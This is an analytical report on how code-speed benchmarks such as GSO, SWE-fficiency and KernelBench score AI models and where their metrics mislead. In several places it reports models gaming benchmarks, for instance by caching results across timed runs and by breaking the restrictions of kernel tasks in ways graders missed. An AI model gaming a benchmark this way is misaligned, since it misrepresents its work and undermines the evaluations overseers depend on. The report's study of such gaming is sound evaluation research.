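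In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly large effect on whole repositories. They argue that coding agents (models working in a scaffold) often fail because they miss the slow part of the program, stop at the first speedup or test their changes too narrowly. Their system, PerfAgent, first runs a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time, and gives the model a short summary. After the model submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the project, runs the relevant tests, profiles the new code and asks the model to continue. It allows up to five submissions and keeps the fastest correct one.

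One GSO task asks for a faster way to replace text in NumPy arrays. GPT-5.1's first patch achieved a speedup of 1.40, and its second achieved 2.36. The profiler showed that the code still spent a lot of time creating an object for each array element, which the model couldn't avoid at the level where it was working. It then wrote a dedicated function in C, and its third and fourth patches reached 5.56 and 5.87. The fifth was slightly slower, so PerfAgent kept the fourth. In OpenHands, the same model stopped at the first shortcut it found.

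The table shows the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 came within 5% of the expert's speedup or beat it. Deng and colleagues had removed patches that their detector flagged as benchmark gaming, which means scoring well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

| Setup | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, one run | 19.6% | 26% |
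| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 17.7% | 39% |
| OpenHands, best of five runs | 26.5% | 68% |
| Repeated submissions with timing feedback only | 29.4% | 46% |
| PerfAgent | 39.2% | 74% |

With PerfAgent, GPT-5.1 scored well above the 27.5% that the newer GPT-5.2 scored on the April GSO leaderboard, where all entries used OpenHands. More attempts explain only part of this gain. The best-of-five setup used the hidden tests, which PerfAgent never saw, to help choose among its patches, and it cost almost four times as much per task as PerfAgent ($11.01 against $2.88). Just telling the model how to use a profiler didn't help on GSO, where it scored 16.7%.

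PerfAgent's results also depended on its budget, which was $5 per task in the results above. When Deng and colleagues doubled the limit to $10 on SWE-fficiency-Lite, the average speedup rose from 2.67 to 4.02. Much of this gain was already present after the first submission, when the average rose from 1.70 to 2.73. At $5, the model reached the limit before submitting anything on 11 of the 100 tasks, compared with 2 at $10. The share of tasks that matched the expert rose much less, from 75% to 79% before removing gamed patches and from 74% to 77% after. With a single run at each limit, a difference of 3 or 4 tasks could easily be chance. Someone who looked only at this share might have concluded that the extra money made little difference.

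Stronger elicitation can also lead to more cheating. An early version of the setup with timing feedback only reported the average time over many repetitions of the workload. The model learned from this feedback that it could store a result on the first repetition and reuse it on the rest. Its score on SWE-fficiency-Lite was 62%, but fell to 44% without the gamed patches. Timing only the first repetition reduced the number of gamed patches from 18 to 3.

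### Tasks that other systems already solve

Pooled coverage is the share of tasks that at least one of several submissions solves. Chen and colleagues measured it for 10 public submissions in their 2026 audit of repository benchmarks. They included only tasks on which the expert's patch still met the benchmark's own standard in every rerun on four types of cloud machine, which left 39 GSO tasks and 411 SWE-fficiency tasks. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of these 450 tasks, or 85.3%. Every task had a patch that passed the tests, and all but one had a correct patch that beat the baseline.

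Chen and colleagues conclude that workflows combining several agents have little room left to improve, if improvement is measured only by how many more tasks reach the expert's speed. They describe the estimate as optimistic and don't claim that any single submission solves all 384 tasks. Still, readers could easily take "85% solved" to mean that the benchmarks are nearly used up.

A simple calculation shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose all tasks are equally hard and each of ten independent submissions has a 17.5% chance of solving any given one. The expected pooled coverage is

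$$1 - (1 - 0.175)^{10} \approx 0.85$$

So ten systems can have a pooled coverage of 85% even if each one fails more than 80% of the tasks and still has a lot of room to improve.

The real submissions were stronger than that and less independent. Chen and colleagues report that each of eight submissions beat the expert on between 38 and 259 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks. If successes at those rates were independent and the tasks equally hard, the eight submissions would together miss only 1.5% of tasks, or about 6 of the 411. The ten submissions actually missed 57. The failures must therefore cluster on certain tasks, which are either much harder than the rest or have targets that are nearly impossible to reach. This supports the view that a larger pool of similar systems wouldn't add much on SWE-fficiency.

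On GSO, the April scores of the same eight submissions would give 82% coverage under independence, and the ten submissions covered 30 of the 39 tasks, or 77%. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance. (The individual rates are for the full benchmarks and the coverage is for the valid tasks, so both comparisons are approximate.)

A single system still has a lot of room to improve on either benchmark. The best submission beat the expert on 52% of SWE-fficiency tasks, while at least one submission in the pool matched or beat the expert on 86% of the valid ones. On GSO the figures were 41% and 77%. A model that succeeded on every task that at least one existing model can already do would score more than 30 points higher than the current leader.

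Running one model many times doesn't reliably bring its score close to 100%. The five OpenHands runs in Deng and colleagues' study would together have solved 66% of GSO tasks if each run had an independent 19.6% chance on every task. They solved 26.5%, so most of the successes were on the same tasks, and a model's failures on GSO seem largely consistent from run to run. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the same calculation predicts 78% and the runs solved 68%, so repeated attempts helped nearly as much as independence would imply.

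Gamed patches could inflate pooled coverage, since one undetected exploit among ten submissions can make a task look solved. Chen and colleagues check that patches pass the tests and reach the expert's speed, but don't describe removing gamed ones. The size of the problem depends on the model. In Deng and colleagues' results for OpenHands, removing gamed patches lowered GPT-5.1's score by only 1 point on each benchmark, but the open-source model Kimi-K2 lost 4 points on SWE-fficiency-Lite and 6 on GSO.

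If each of the ten submissions had gamed a random 1% of tasks, the 85% coverage would fall to about 84% once the gamed results were removed. If each had gamed 6%, it would fall to about 73%. The drop could be larger if models mostly cheat on tasks that they can't solve honestly. Lucky timings may also make a few patches count as matching the expert's when they are slightly slower.

Pooled coverage gives a lower bound on the effective ceiling, because any task that some system has solved without gaming must be passable. The ceiling on the 450 tasks is therefore at least 85%, or somewhat less after allowing for gaming. SWE-fficiency's low official scores, which weight failures in a way that lets a few tasks dominate, don't show this.

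### Tasks that no system solves

The 66 uncovered tasks are the closest thing in this data to real inability, but the best public patches for them usually achieved most of the expert's speedup. The median was 85.3% of the expert's speedup on the 9 GSO tasks and 87.9% on the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks. On 27 of the SWE-fficiency tasks, the best patch reached at least 90%. On eight others it reached only 10–50%, and on one it reached less than 10%.

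Chen and colleagues examined whether the models had missed the expert's idea. They had GPT-5.5 sort the expert's patch and the best public patch for each task into broad categories, such as a better algorithm or better use of memory, and checked the labels by hand. The two patches fell into the same category on 32 of the 66 tasks. The median public patch reached 89.8% of the expert's speedup when the categories matched and 81.1% when they differed. But half of the same-category patches were still below 90%, and 11 patches with a different approach were above it. Chen and colleagues infer that models often find a useful idea but don't apply it broadly or carefully enough.

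These categories are coarse, since two patches that both improve an algorithm may have little else in common, but the explanation fits what Deng and colleagues observed. On GSO, the average speedup rose from about 2.5 after PerfAgent's first submission to 6.4 after the fifth, so a model that stops early can miss much of the possible speedup. Some of the 66 tasks may therefore reflect weak elicitation more than a limit of the models. Finding out how many would require rerunning them in a better scaffold.

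The evidence for a real limit is stronger for work in lower-level languages. With PerfAgent, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 50% of the GSO tasks that need only Python, but on only 31.7% of those where the expert also changed code in a language such as C or Rust. The profiler more than doubled the score on this second group, from 11.7% with OpenHands to at least 25% in both versions that used it, so the remaining gap is harder to explain by a failure to find the slow code.

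### Keeping, repairing or replacing a benchmark

Unpassable tasks can be fixed or removed, but removing many of them makes the benchmark less precise. Using only the 39 valid GSO tasks instead of all 102 would raise the gap needed to distinguish two models scoring near 30% from about 13 points to 20. For SWE-fficiency, using 411 tasks instead of 498 would keep the gap near 6 points. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish their audit results, leakage checks and hidden test requirements, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. Reporting both scores keeps old results comparable and shows how much the flawed tasks matter.

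Fixing tests doesn't help with contamination, which requires new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of software engineering tasks by practicing engineers. It has 100 tasks, 76 of which remain private. Before release, the expert's solution to each task had to score full marks and the untouched code had to score zero. That check alone wouldn't have caught the Pylint flaw, because the developers' own fix used the right function name. However, nearly half of the tasks also come with other patches that the grader has to classify correctly, including alternative solutions and lazy or adversarial ones. These can expose tests that are too strict or too lenient.

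New benchmarks can also bring back the problem when their builders select for difficulty, as Pigott did for the final 100 tasks. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken, and models fail all of those and 20% of the rest. Keeping only the failed tasks leaves 50 broken ones and 190 that work, so the share of broken tasks rises from 5% to 21%. Stricter selection raises that share further, which makes it more important to check the remaining tasks.

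When poor elicitation lowers scores, the remedy is to retest the models, not to abandon the benchmark. The old and new scores then need separate labels. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI gave the new setup a new version number, reran key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

Even if several systems together cover most of the tasks, the benchmark can still be useful for comparing individual systems. For evaluating teams of agents, Chen and colleagues suggest stronger reference targets. Targets are easier to strengthen for fast code than for bug fixes, because a faster patch can become the new target once someone has checked that it doesn't game the benchmark. They also suggest making the tasks more realistic. Current benchmarks often give the model a ready-made workload, whereas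 an engineer usually starts with profiles or complaints about slow responses and has to work out what to speed up.

The best reason to keep a benchmark is that it has working tasks that no well-elicited system can solve. To confirm that an unsolved task works, the benchmark's maintainers could ask an engineer who hasn't seen the reference solution to attempt it with the same instructions and tests.

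## Counting the tasks that reach a set speed

The simplest way to score fast code is to pick a minimum speed and count the tasks on which the model's code is correct and at least that fast. KernelBench and GSO both work this way. KernelBench compares the speed of the model's kernel with that of the PyTorch code it replaces, while GSO compares the speed of the model's patch with that of an expert's.

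### KernelBench and fast_p

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a single metric for ranking models, because some models write a few very fast kernels and others write many correct but slow ones. Their metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup is greater than p:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p)$$

Here N is the number of tasks, and the term in the sum is 1 if task i meets both conditions and 0 if it doesn't. At p = 0 every correct kernel counts, so fast_0 is the share of correct kernels. At p = 1 a kernel also has to be faster than PyTorch, and at p = 2 it has to be more than twice as fast. A kernel is correct if its output matches PyTorch's, within a small tolerance, on five random inputs.

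The original results, from February 2025, mostly use p = 1. Each model had one attempt at each of the 250 PyTorch workloads, and the baseline was PyTorch's standard mode. The scores change a lot when the baseline is PyTorch's compiler instead. The last column combines the three groups, weighted by size.

| fast_1 | One operation (100 tasks) | Short sequence (100) | Whole network (50) | All 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
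| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% | 1.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best overall, but it beat PyTorch on only one whole network, while o1 did so on six.

A variant called fast_p@k counts a task if at least one of k attempts is correct and fast enough. On the short sequences, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with a hundred, but it still wrote no correct kernel for 34 of the convolution tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues let models revise their kernels using error messages and timings, fast_1 rose from 12% to 43% in the first group, from 36% to 72% in the second, and from 12% to 18% in the third.

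### GSO and Opt_p@K

Seventy of GSO's 102 tasks come from two Python libraries, NumPy and pandas. Shetty and colleagues had a language model find past changes that improved performance and write tests for them. They ran the tests before and after each change, kept the changes with a clear speedup, and reviewed the candidates by hand. The experts' patches change a median of 108 lines, compared with 6 in SWE-bench Verified.

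The model sees one performance test, but the score depends on further tests with different inputs. GSO combines the speedup ratios from the n tests into one number with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{n}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{\text{model},j}\,/\,T_{\text{expert},j}}$$

where T is the runtime on test j. An attempt succeeds if the patch passes every correctness check and S is at least p. Opt_p@K is the share of tasks with at least one success in K attempts:

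$$\text{Opt}_p@K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\exists\, k \le K:\ \text{correct}_{i,k} \wedge S_{i,k} \ge p)$$

Shetty and colleagues write the metric as Opt@K when p is 0.95, the official threshold. The ratio of the model's runtime to the expert's, averaged over the tests, can then be at most 1/0.95, so the model's code can take about 5% longer on average. If there is one test and the expert's code takes 2 seconds, a patch that takes 2.1 seconds passes and one that takes 2.2 seconds fails.

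The extra tests make it hard to pass with a shortcut that only works for the visible input. Suppose the expert made four tests run 5 times as fast, while the model makes the visible test run 10 times as fast and leaves the other three unchanged. The model's runtimes relative to the expert's are 0.5, 5, 5 and 5, which average 3.9, so S is only 0.26.

The 5% allowance also reduces failures caused by timing noise. If S varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3%, a patch exactly as fast as the expert's would fail half the time at p = 1, but only about 5% of the time at p = 0.95.

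### The threshold sets the difficulty

In Shetty and colleagues' first results, the same Claude 4.0 patches scored 70% at p = 0, where only correctness counts, and under 5% at p = 0.95. Claude 4.0 could usually change the code without breaking it, but it almost never matched the expert's speed. Knowing what to change wasn't enough either, since OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 5.7% even when Shetty and colleagues gave it a written plan based on the expert's patch.

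The threshold also affects whether the benchmark can separate models. At p = 0, o4-mini scored 45%, about 25 points or 3.7 standard errors below Claude 4.0. At p = 0.95, every model scored between 0% and 5%. Even a gap of five solved tasks to none would occur about 6% of the time between two equally good models. At its official threshold, GSO therefore barely separated the models when it was released, although the same patches clearly separated them on correctness.

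A threshold usually separates models best when their scores are in the middle of the range, just as a test question is most informative when the test taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. GSO's leaderboard describes p as a way to adjust difficulty, and Ouyang and colleagues also expect to raise p as models improve. They suggest values below 1 when training models, because PyTorch's kernels are so fast that reaching even part of their speed is progress.

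Raising the threshold p takes little work because the tasks and measured runtimes stay the same. But it only helps if some models are faster than others above the old threshold. On a task where the expert's code is already close to the hardware limit, no model could pass at p = 2.

### Reading the whole curve

Plotting the score against p shows the results for every threshold. The curve never rises as p increases, because a patch that reaches a high speed also reaches every lower one. Its height at p = 0 is the share of correct patches. A steep drop means many patches have about the same speed, so a small change in the threshold would change the score a lot.

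Researchers who compare numerical software have long used almost the same plot, the performance profile, which Dolan and Moré introduced in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002). For each problem, researchers divide a program's runtime by that of the fastest program in the comparison. The profile shows the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ. At τ = 1, this is the share on which the program was the fastest, and at very large τ, it is the share the program solved at all.

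On a GSO task with one test, S ≥ p means that the model's code takes at most 1/p times as long to run as the expert's. GSO's curve is therefore a performance profile with τ = 1/p, except that it compares runtimes with the expert's instead of the fastest program's. The official threshold corresponds to τ = 1.05, and p = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 2.

An advantage of using a fixed expert is that GSO's curves for existing models don't move when a new model is added. In Dolan and Moré's version, adding a very fast program changes the best time on many problems, which moves the other programs' curves. Gould and Scott showed in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2016) that this can reverse the apparent order of two programs.

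The area under the whole fast_p curve equals the average speedup, with failed tasks counted as 0. For GSO, the area under the curve between p = 0 and p = 1 equals the average of S, with failures counted as 0 and values above 1 capped at 1, so it is effectively a score with partial credit.

The curves of two models can cross. For example, one model might solve 9 of 10 tasks at 80% of the expert's speed, while another solves only 5 but is 10% faster than the expert on each. The first model scores 90% and the second 50% at any threshold up to 0.8, but at 0.95 the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different users. The first model is the better choice for someone who wants a modest speedup on most programs.

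Deng and colleagues found a real case of this when they tested GPT-5.1 on GSO in several setups. They reported the share of patches that were correct, the share that were also at least 1.2 times as fast as the old code, and the share that reached 95% of the expert's speed. These figures include gamed patches.

| Setup for GPT-5.1 | Correct | 1.2 times the old speed | 95% of the expert's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
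| OpenHands | 88.2% | 46.1% | 20.6% |
| Repeated submissions, timing feedback | 91.2% | 67.6% | 33.3% |
| Repeated submissions, timing and test feedback | 96.1% | 47.1% | 24.5% |
| PerfAgent | 96.1% | 77.5% | 44.1% |

Adding test feedback to timing feedback raised correctness by 5 points, but the share of tasks that reached a 1.2-fold speedup fell by 20 points. A comparison based only on correctness would have favored the setup that produced slower code.

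In the table, OpenHands and PerfAgent differ most at the middle threshold. They are 8 points apart on correctness (about 2.1 standard errors), 31 at the middle threshold (about 4.9) and 24 at the strictest (about 3.7). The middle threshold uses the old code as its reference, so it isn't strictly a point on GSO's curve. Still, the pattern is expected, because nearly every setup writes correct code and none reliably matches the expert, which makes the range in between the most informative.

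### What a single threshold leaves out

A score based on one threshold treats a patch just below the threshold the same as a patch that doesn't run. In Chen and colleagues' data, there were 66 tasks where none of the ten submissions matched the expert. Of the 660 attempts at these tasks, 160 failed the tests, 3 didn't finish, and 46 were correct but no faster than the old code. The other 451 made the program faster but score zero under a rule that requires the expert's speed.

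A model also gets no extra credit for beating the expert. In one GSO task that involves reading image files, the human developer added a simple check, but o4-mini rewrote the parser to read only the essential metadata instead of decompressing whole frames, which reduced the work from quadratic to linear. Shetty and colleagues consider this fundamentally better than the human solution, but the leaderboard counts it as one success, the same as a patch at 95% of the expert's speed. They therefore treat speedup as an important secondary metric.

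The third problem is that steady progress can look like a sudden jump followed by a plateau. Suppose a model's speedup ratios on 100 tasks are spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.95, and each new version makes every patch 10% faster. At a threshold of 0.95, the first version scores about 0%, the second 43%, the third 82% and the fourth 100%. The fifth also scores 100%, even though all four improvements were the same size.

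Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument about language models in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability q, its chance of a perfect answer is q¹⁰, so raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95 raises that chance from 11% to 35% to 60%. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

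A common reply is that people often care about the strict metric. Someone who asks for a sum has no use for an answer with only most of the digits correct. Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by training loss, which measures how well they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when measured with continuous metrics. So some jumps may be real rather than a result of the metric chosen.

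The first reply is weaker for fast code than for arithmetic. A patch that reaches 90% of the expert's speed gives its users most of the benefit, so a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at 95% doesn't reflect a jump in value. The reply is stronger for correctness, because a fast program with wrong output is usually worthless. Some programs also have time limits that matter to users. A game that draws 60 frames per second has about 16.7 milliseconds per frame, and a function that takes slightly longer causes visible stutter.

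### Why benchmarks still use thresholds

A threshold metric, such as "the model matched the expert on 41% of tasks", is easy to understand. An average speedup of 1.8 is harder to interpret because it could mean a moderate gain on every task or a huge gain on a few.

Extreme results also can't dominate the score. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost all zeros, then does an ordinary matrix multiplication. Multiplying each row of the other matrix by a single number gives the same answer, and Ouyang and colleagues report that several models got speedups of more than 12x this way. This is a good optimization, but it only helps on one task. Under fast_1 it adds 0.4 points to the score, the same as a 1.1x speedup on any other task.

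Each task counts once, so a reader can also work out the net change in successes from the difference between two scores. On GSO, each additional success adds 0.98 points. The usual formula for the standard error applies too.

A threshold relative to an expert can also make results easier to compare across computers. Shetty and colleagues timed model patches on three machines with 16, 32 and 64 processor cores. The raw speedups differed considerably between machines, but the researchers report that Opt@K didn't change as long as each task had enough computing resources.

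These are good reasons to publish a threshold score, but they don't justify any particular threshold. Most of the losses come from publishing the score at only one threshold. The runtimes already measured are enough to plot the score at every threshold, which takes little extra work.

### GSO's best score since 2025

Shetty and colleagues released GSO on May 30, 2025, when the best score was under 5%. In GSO's summer 2025 update, OpenAI's o3 ranked first, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 close behind. According to GSO's blog, Claude Opus 4.5 later became the first model to reach 25%, and the progress came partly from earlier and faster experimentation. By the end of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 41.2%.

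Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering*, at 44.1%. This is a gain since April, but it could easily be chance. The list omits newer models such as Claude Mythos 5, so the best current model may score higher. The official leaderboard also has a separate column that adjusts for gaming.

Models improved mainly by writing faster code rather than by making fewer mistakes. In 2025, at most 7% of Claude 4.0's correct patches reached the official speed threshold (5% out of 70%), compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 in OpenHands (20.6% out of 88.2%). If only correctness had improved, GPT-5.1 would have scored about 6% instead of 20.6%. These numbers can't show whether speed rose gradually or suddenly, because that depends on the rest of the curve.

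### Pass marks in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used speed thresholds to help decide whether a model could automate AI research. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a kernels task that a model passes by reaching a 100-fold speedup. It estimates that a person would need about one hour to reach a 4-fold speedup and about eight hours to reach a 200-fold one. In another task, the model speeds up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. The pass mark was a 4-fold speedup, which matches an expert's solution and which Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work.

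Anthropic used these marks to rule out a dangerous capability. A model that can't do a day of well-defined engineering is very unlikely to be able to replace a researcher, so missing the marks was strong evidence of low risk. Reaching them is much weaker evidence of high risk, because research also involves long projects, unclear goals and working with other people.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached a best speedup of 252 on the kernels task and averaged above 100. It reached 16.5 on the training task. It passed the marks on most tasks in the same set, and Anthropic concluded that the tasks were no longer useful for ruling out the capability. The company relied partly on a survey of 18 staff members, none of whom thought the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher.

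The speedups could still rise after that. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the later results:

| Task | Pass mark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, best speedup | 100 | 252 | 190 | 399 |
| Language model training, average speedup | 4 | 17 | 34 | 52 |

The speedups still differ by a factor of two or three, but every column counts as "passed" on the original question. Anthropic's estimates of human effort also stop at a speedup of 200. If the relationship between its two estimates continued as a power law, a speedup of 399 would correspond to about 12 hours of human work. A research project can take months, so even a reliable extrapolation would be little evidence of whether a model can replace a researcher.

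Scores on the kernels task are also hard to compare because each is the best of several attempts, so it depends on luck and the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on the kernels task, but twice as high as Opus 4.5 on the training task.

Anthropic had earlier used two other versions of the kernels task that prohibited certain optimizations. Recent models reached the top scores on both. The scaffold repeatedly prompted them to look for further improvements, and they often broke the restrictions in response, in ways that the grader didn't catch. Anthropic stopped treating these versions as reliable.

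In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still reports results on such tasks for comparison with earlier models, but no longer bases its decision on them. It relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing senior researchers, and on whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic also cites the automated results as a sign that capabilities are improving along the existing trend instead of speeding up. This evidence has to come from the underlying scores, because pass marks don't show a trend.

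## Averaging speedups into one number

An average can count every gain in speed, including those just short of a threshold. But there are several ways to average, and they can rank the same models differently.

### Three kinds of mean

For speedups $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are

$$AM = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad GM = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad HM = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}$$

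The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of n speedups is the nth root of their product. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. If all the speedups are equal, so are the three means. Otherwise the harmonic mean is the lowest and the arithmetic mean the highest.

Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one of two tests ten times slower and the other a thousand times faster, so its speedups are 0.1 and 1000. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is 500, the geometric mean is 10 and the harmonic mean is 0.2.

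This patch makes one test 10 times slower and another 1,000 times faster, so whether it reduces the total running time depends on how long each test takes. If each test took 1 second with the old code, the new code takes 10 seconds for one and 0.001 seconds for the other. The total rises from 2 seconds to about 10, an overall speedup of about 0.2, which is the harmonic mean of the two speedups. If each test instead takes 1 second with the new code, the old code took 0.1 seconds for one and 1,000 seconds for the other. The total falls from about 1,000 seconds to 2, an overall speedup of about 500, which is the arithmetic mean.

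The harmonic mean is the overall speedup in total runtime if all tasks took equally long before the change, and the arithmetic mean is the overall speedup if they all take equally long afterwards. The geometric mean has no such general interpretation. It multiplies the speedups together before taking the root, so doubling the speed of one task exactly cancels out halving the speed of another.

Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for combining the tests within a GSO task because models do submit patches that speed up some tests and slow down others, and a geometric mean can reward such patches. They also considered a risk-adjusted geometric mean, which lowers the score when the speedups vary a lot, but rejected it because it penalizes large gains as well as large losses. With the penalty set to 1, a patch that leaves one test unchanged and makes another 1,000 times faster would score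 only 0.08, compared with 2.0 under the harmonic mean.

### Ratios or total time

Computer scientists debated these means in the 1980s, when they wanted a single number for a computer's speed. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued for the geometric mean for results measured relative to a reference. For example, program X might take 1 second on one task and 4 on another, while program Y takes 2 seconds on each. Y's runtimes relative to X are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. But X's runtimes relative to Y are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower when Y is the reference. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Changing the reference multiplies every program's geometric mean by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking.

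Smith disagreed in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), arguing that a summary of performance should reflect the total time the work takes. In the example above, X and Y tie on the geometric mean, but Y finishes both tasks in 4 seconds and X takes 5. Smith recommended the arithmetic mean for times and the harmonic mean for rates, such as operations per second, and advised against dividing each result by a reference before averaging. In 2024, Eeckhout made a similar case against using the geometric mean for speedups.

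SWE-fficiency can't easily follow all of Smith's advice. It cites both Smith and Eeckhout in support of the harmonic mean, but divides each speedup by the expert's before averaging. If it added up the raw runtimes instead, the longest workload would make up more than a tenth of the total for all 498 tasks, because it takes 257 seconds and the average is 4.5. Dividing by the expert's speedup prevents this, but it lets other tasks dominate the average.

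### Two models on six tasks

Suppose model A matches the expert on five of six tasks, with a speedup ratio of 1.0, but gets 0.05 on the sixth. Model B gets 0.7 on all six.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 0.70 | A |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.84 | 0.70 | A |
| Share of tasks at 0.95 or above | 83% | 0% | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.61 | 0.70 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.24 | 0.70 | B |

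If the expert's code takes 1 second on every task, A's code takes 25 seconds in total, 20 of them on the sixth task, and B's code takes 8.6 seconds. Someone who runs all six programs equally often is therefore much better off with B.

That changes if the sixth program is rarely used. A's code is faster overall if the sixth program accounts for less than about 2.3% of the expert's total runtime. The harmonic mean sets that share at one sixth. Few benchmarks have data on how often people run each workload, so equal weights are mostly a convention.

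### How SWE-fficiency scores a model

Ma and colleagues started from 96,457 pull requests. They kept those that mentioned performance, changed the code meaningfully and did not change the tests, since a change that adds tests probably also adds new behavior. They also required a working environment and at least one existing test that runs the changed code, which left 1,041. Writing workloads for these took about 200 hours. In each of the 498 final tasks, the expert's change cuts the runtime by more than twice the standard deviation of the new runtime. The experts' speedups have a harmonic mean of 2.64, but the largest is about 249,000.

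If a model's patch passes the tests, its score on the task is the model's speedup divided by the expert's. If the patch fails, Ma and colleagues treat the code as unchanged, so the model's speedup is 1 and the score is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios for all 498 tasks.

Ma and colleagues considered reporting the percentage of tasks solved instead. They argue that this percentage would be near 0% for current models and near 100% for later ones, so it would barely distinguish systems at either end. A ratio has no maximum, and it makes beating the expert a visible goal. In a later blog post, they add that if an expert makes a function 10 times faster and a model makes it 1.1 times faster, calling both a success hides an important difference.

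But their own results don't support the prediction about percentages. The models they tested in OpenHands beat the expert on 8% to 52% of tasks, a range where a threshold metric works well. The prediction fits GSO better, since every model scored below 5% there at first.

The harmonic mean also gives limited credit for beating the expert. A model that matched the expert on 497 tasks and was ten times faster on the last one would score 1.002. It would need broad gains to score much higher. A model that was twice as fast as the expert on half of the tasks and equal on the rest would score 1.33.

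The scores are also easy to misread, because they can be far below an agent's typical result. Ma and colleagues write in the blog post that the best agents reached less than 0.23 times the speedup of human experts. The leading submission, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225, but its median ratio to the expert's speedup was 0.986 according to Chen and colleagues, and it beat the expert on 43% of tasks. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks but scored lower, at 0.148.

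### What one bad task costs

The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks, 498, by the sum of the reciprocals of the ratios. Each reciprocal is the model's runtime divided by the expert's. A task where the runtimes are equal adds 1 to the sum, a ratio of 0.5 adds 2 and a ratio of 0.01 adds 100.

The reciprocal of a ratio has no upper limit, so SWE-fficiency sets a floor of 0.001 on each task's ratio, which caps the reciprocal at 1,000. Without the floor, failing the task that the expert sped up 249,000-fold would hold a model's score to about 0.002, even if the model matched the expert on every other task.

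Even with the floor, one task can outweigh all the others. If a model matches the expert on 497 tasks and is at the floor on one, its score is

$$\frac{498}{497 + 1000} \approx 0.33$$

A model whose code takes three times as long as the expert's on every task would get the same score. With two tasks at the floor, the score falls to 0.20. A model with a single task at the floor cannot reach 0.5, however fast its other patches are, because that task alone adds more than twice the number of tasks to the denominator of the harmonic mean.

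How much a failure costs depends on how well the expert did. Because Ma and colleagues count a failed patch as unchanged code, its cost equals the expert's speedup, up to the limit of 1,000:

| Expert's speedup | Ratio for a failed patch | Cost | Score if the other 497 tasks are at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.33 |

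A model could break the tests on a task with a small expert speedup and lose little. But a correct and useful patch can score as low as a failure if the expert's speedup was very large. On the 249,000-fold task, a patch that made the program 200 times faster would still score at the floor.

The same imbalance affects successful patches. On one pandas task, the expert avoided a slow data conversion and got a speedup of 20.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a shortcut that works when no values are missing and got 2.3. The ratio of its speedup to the expert's was 0.11, and the reciprocal of that is about 9. On another pandas task, GPT-5 mini got a speedup of 1.98 and the expert got 1.38, which gives a reciprocal of 0.7, compared with 1 for matching the expert. It would take about 26 wins like that to offset the first task.

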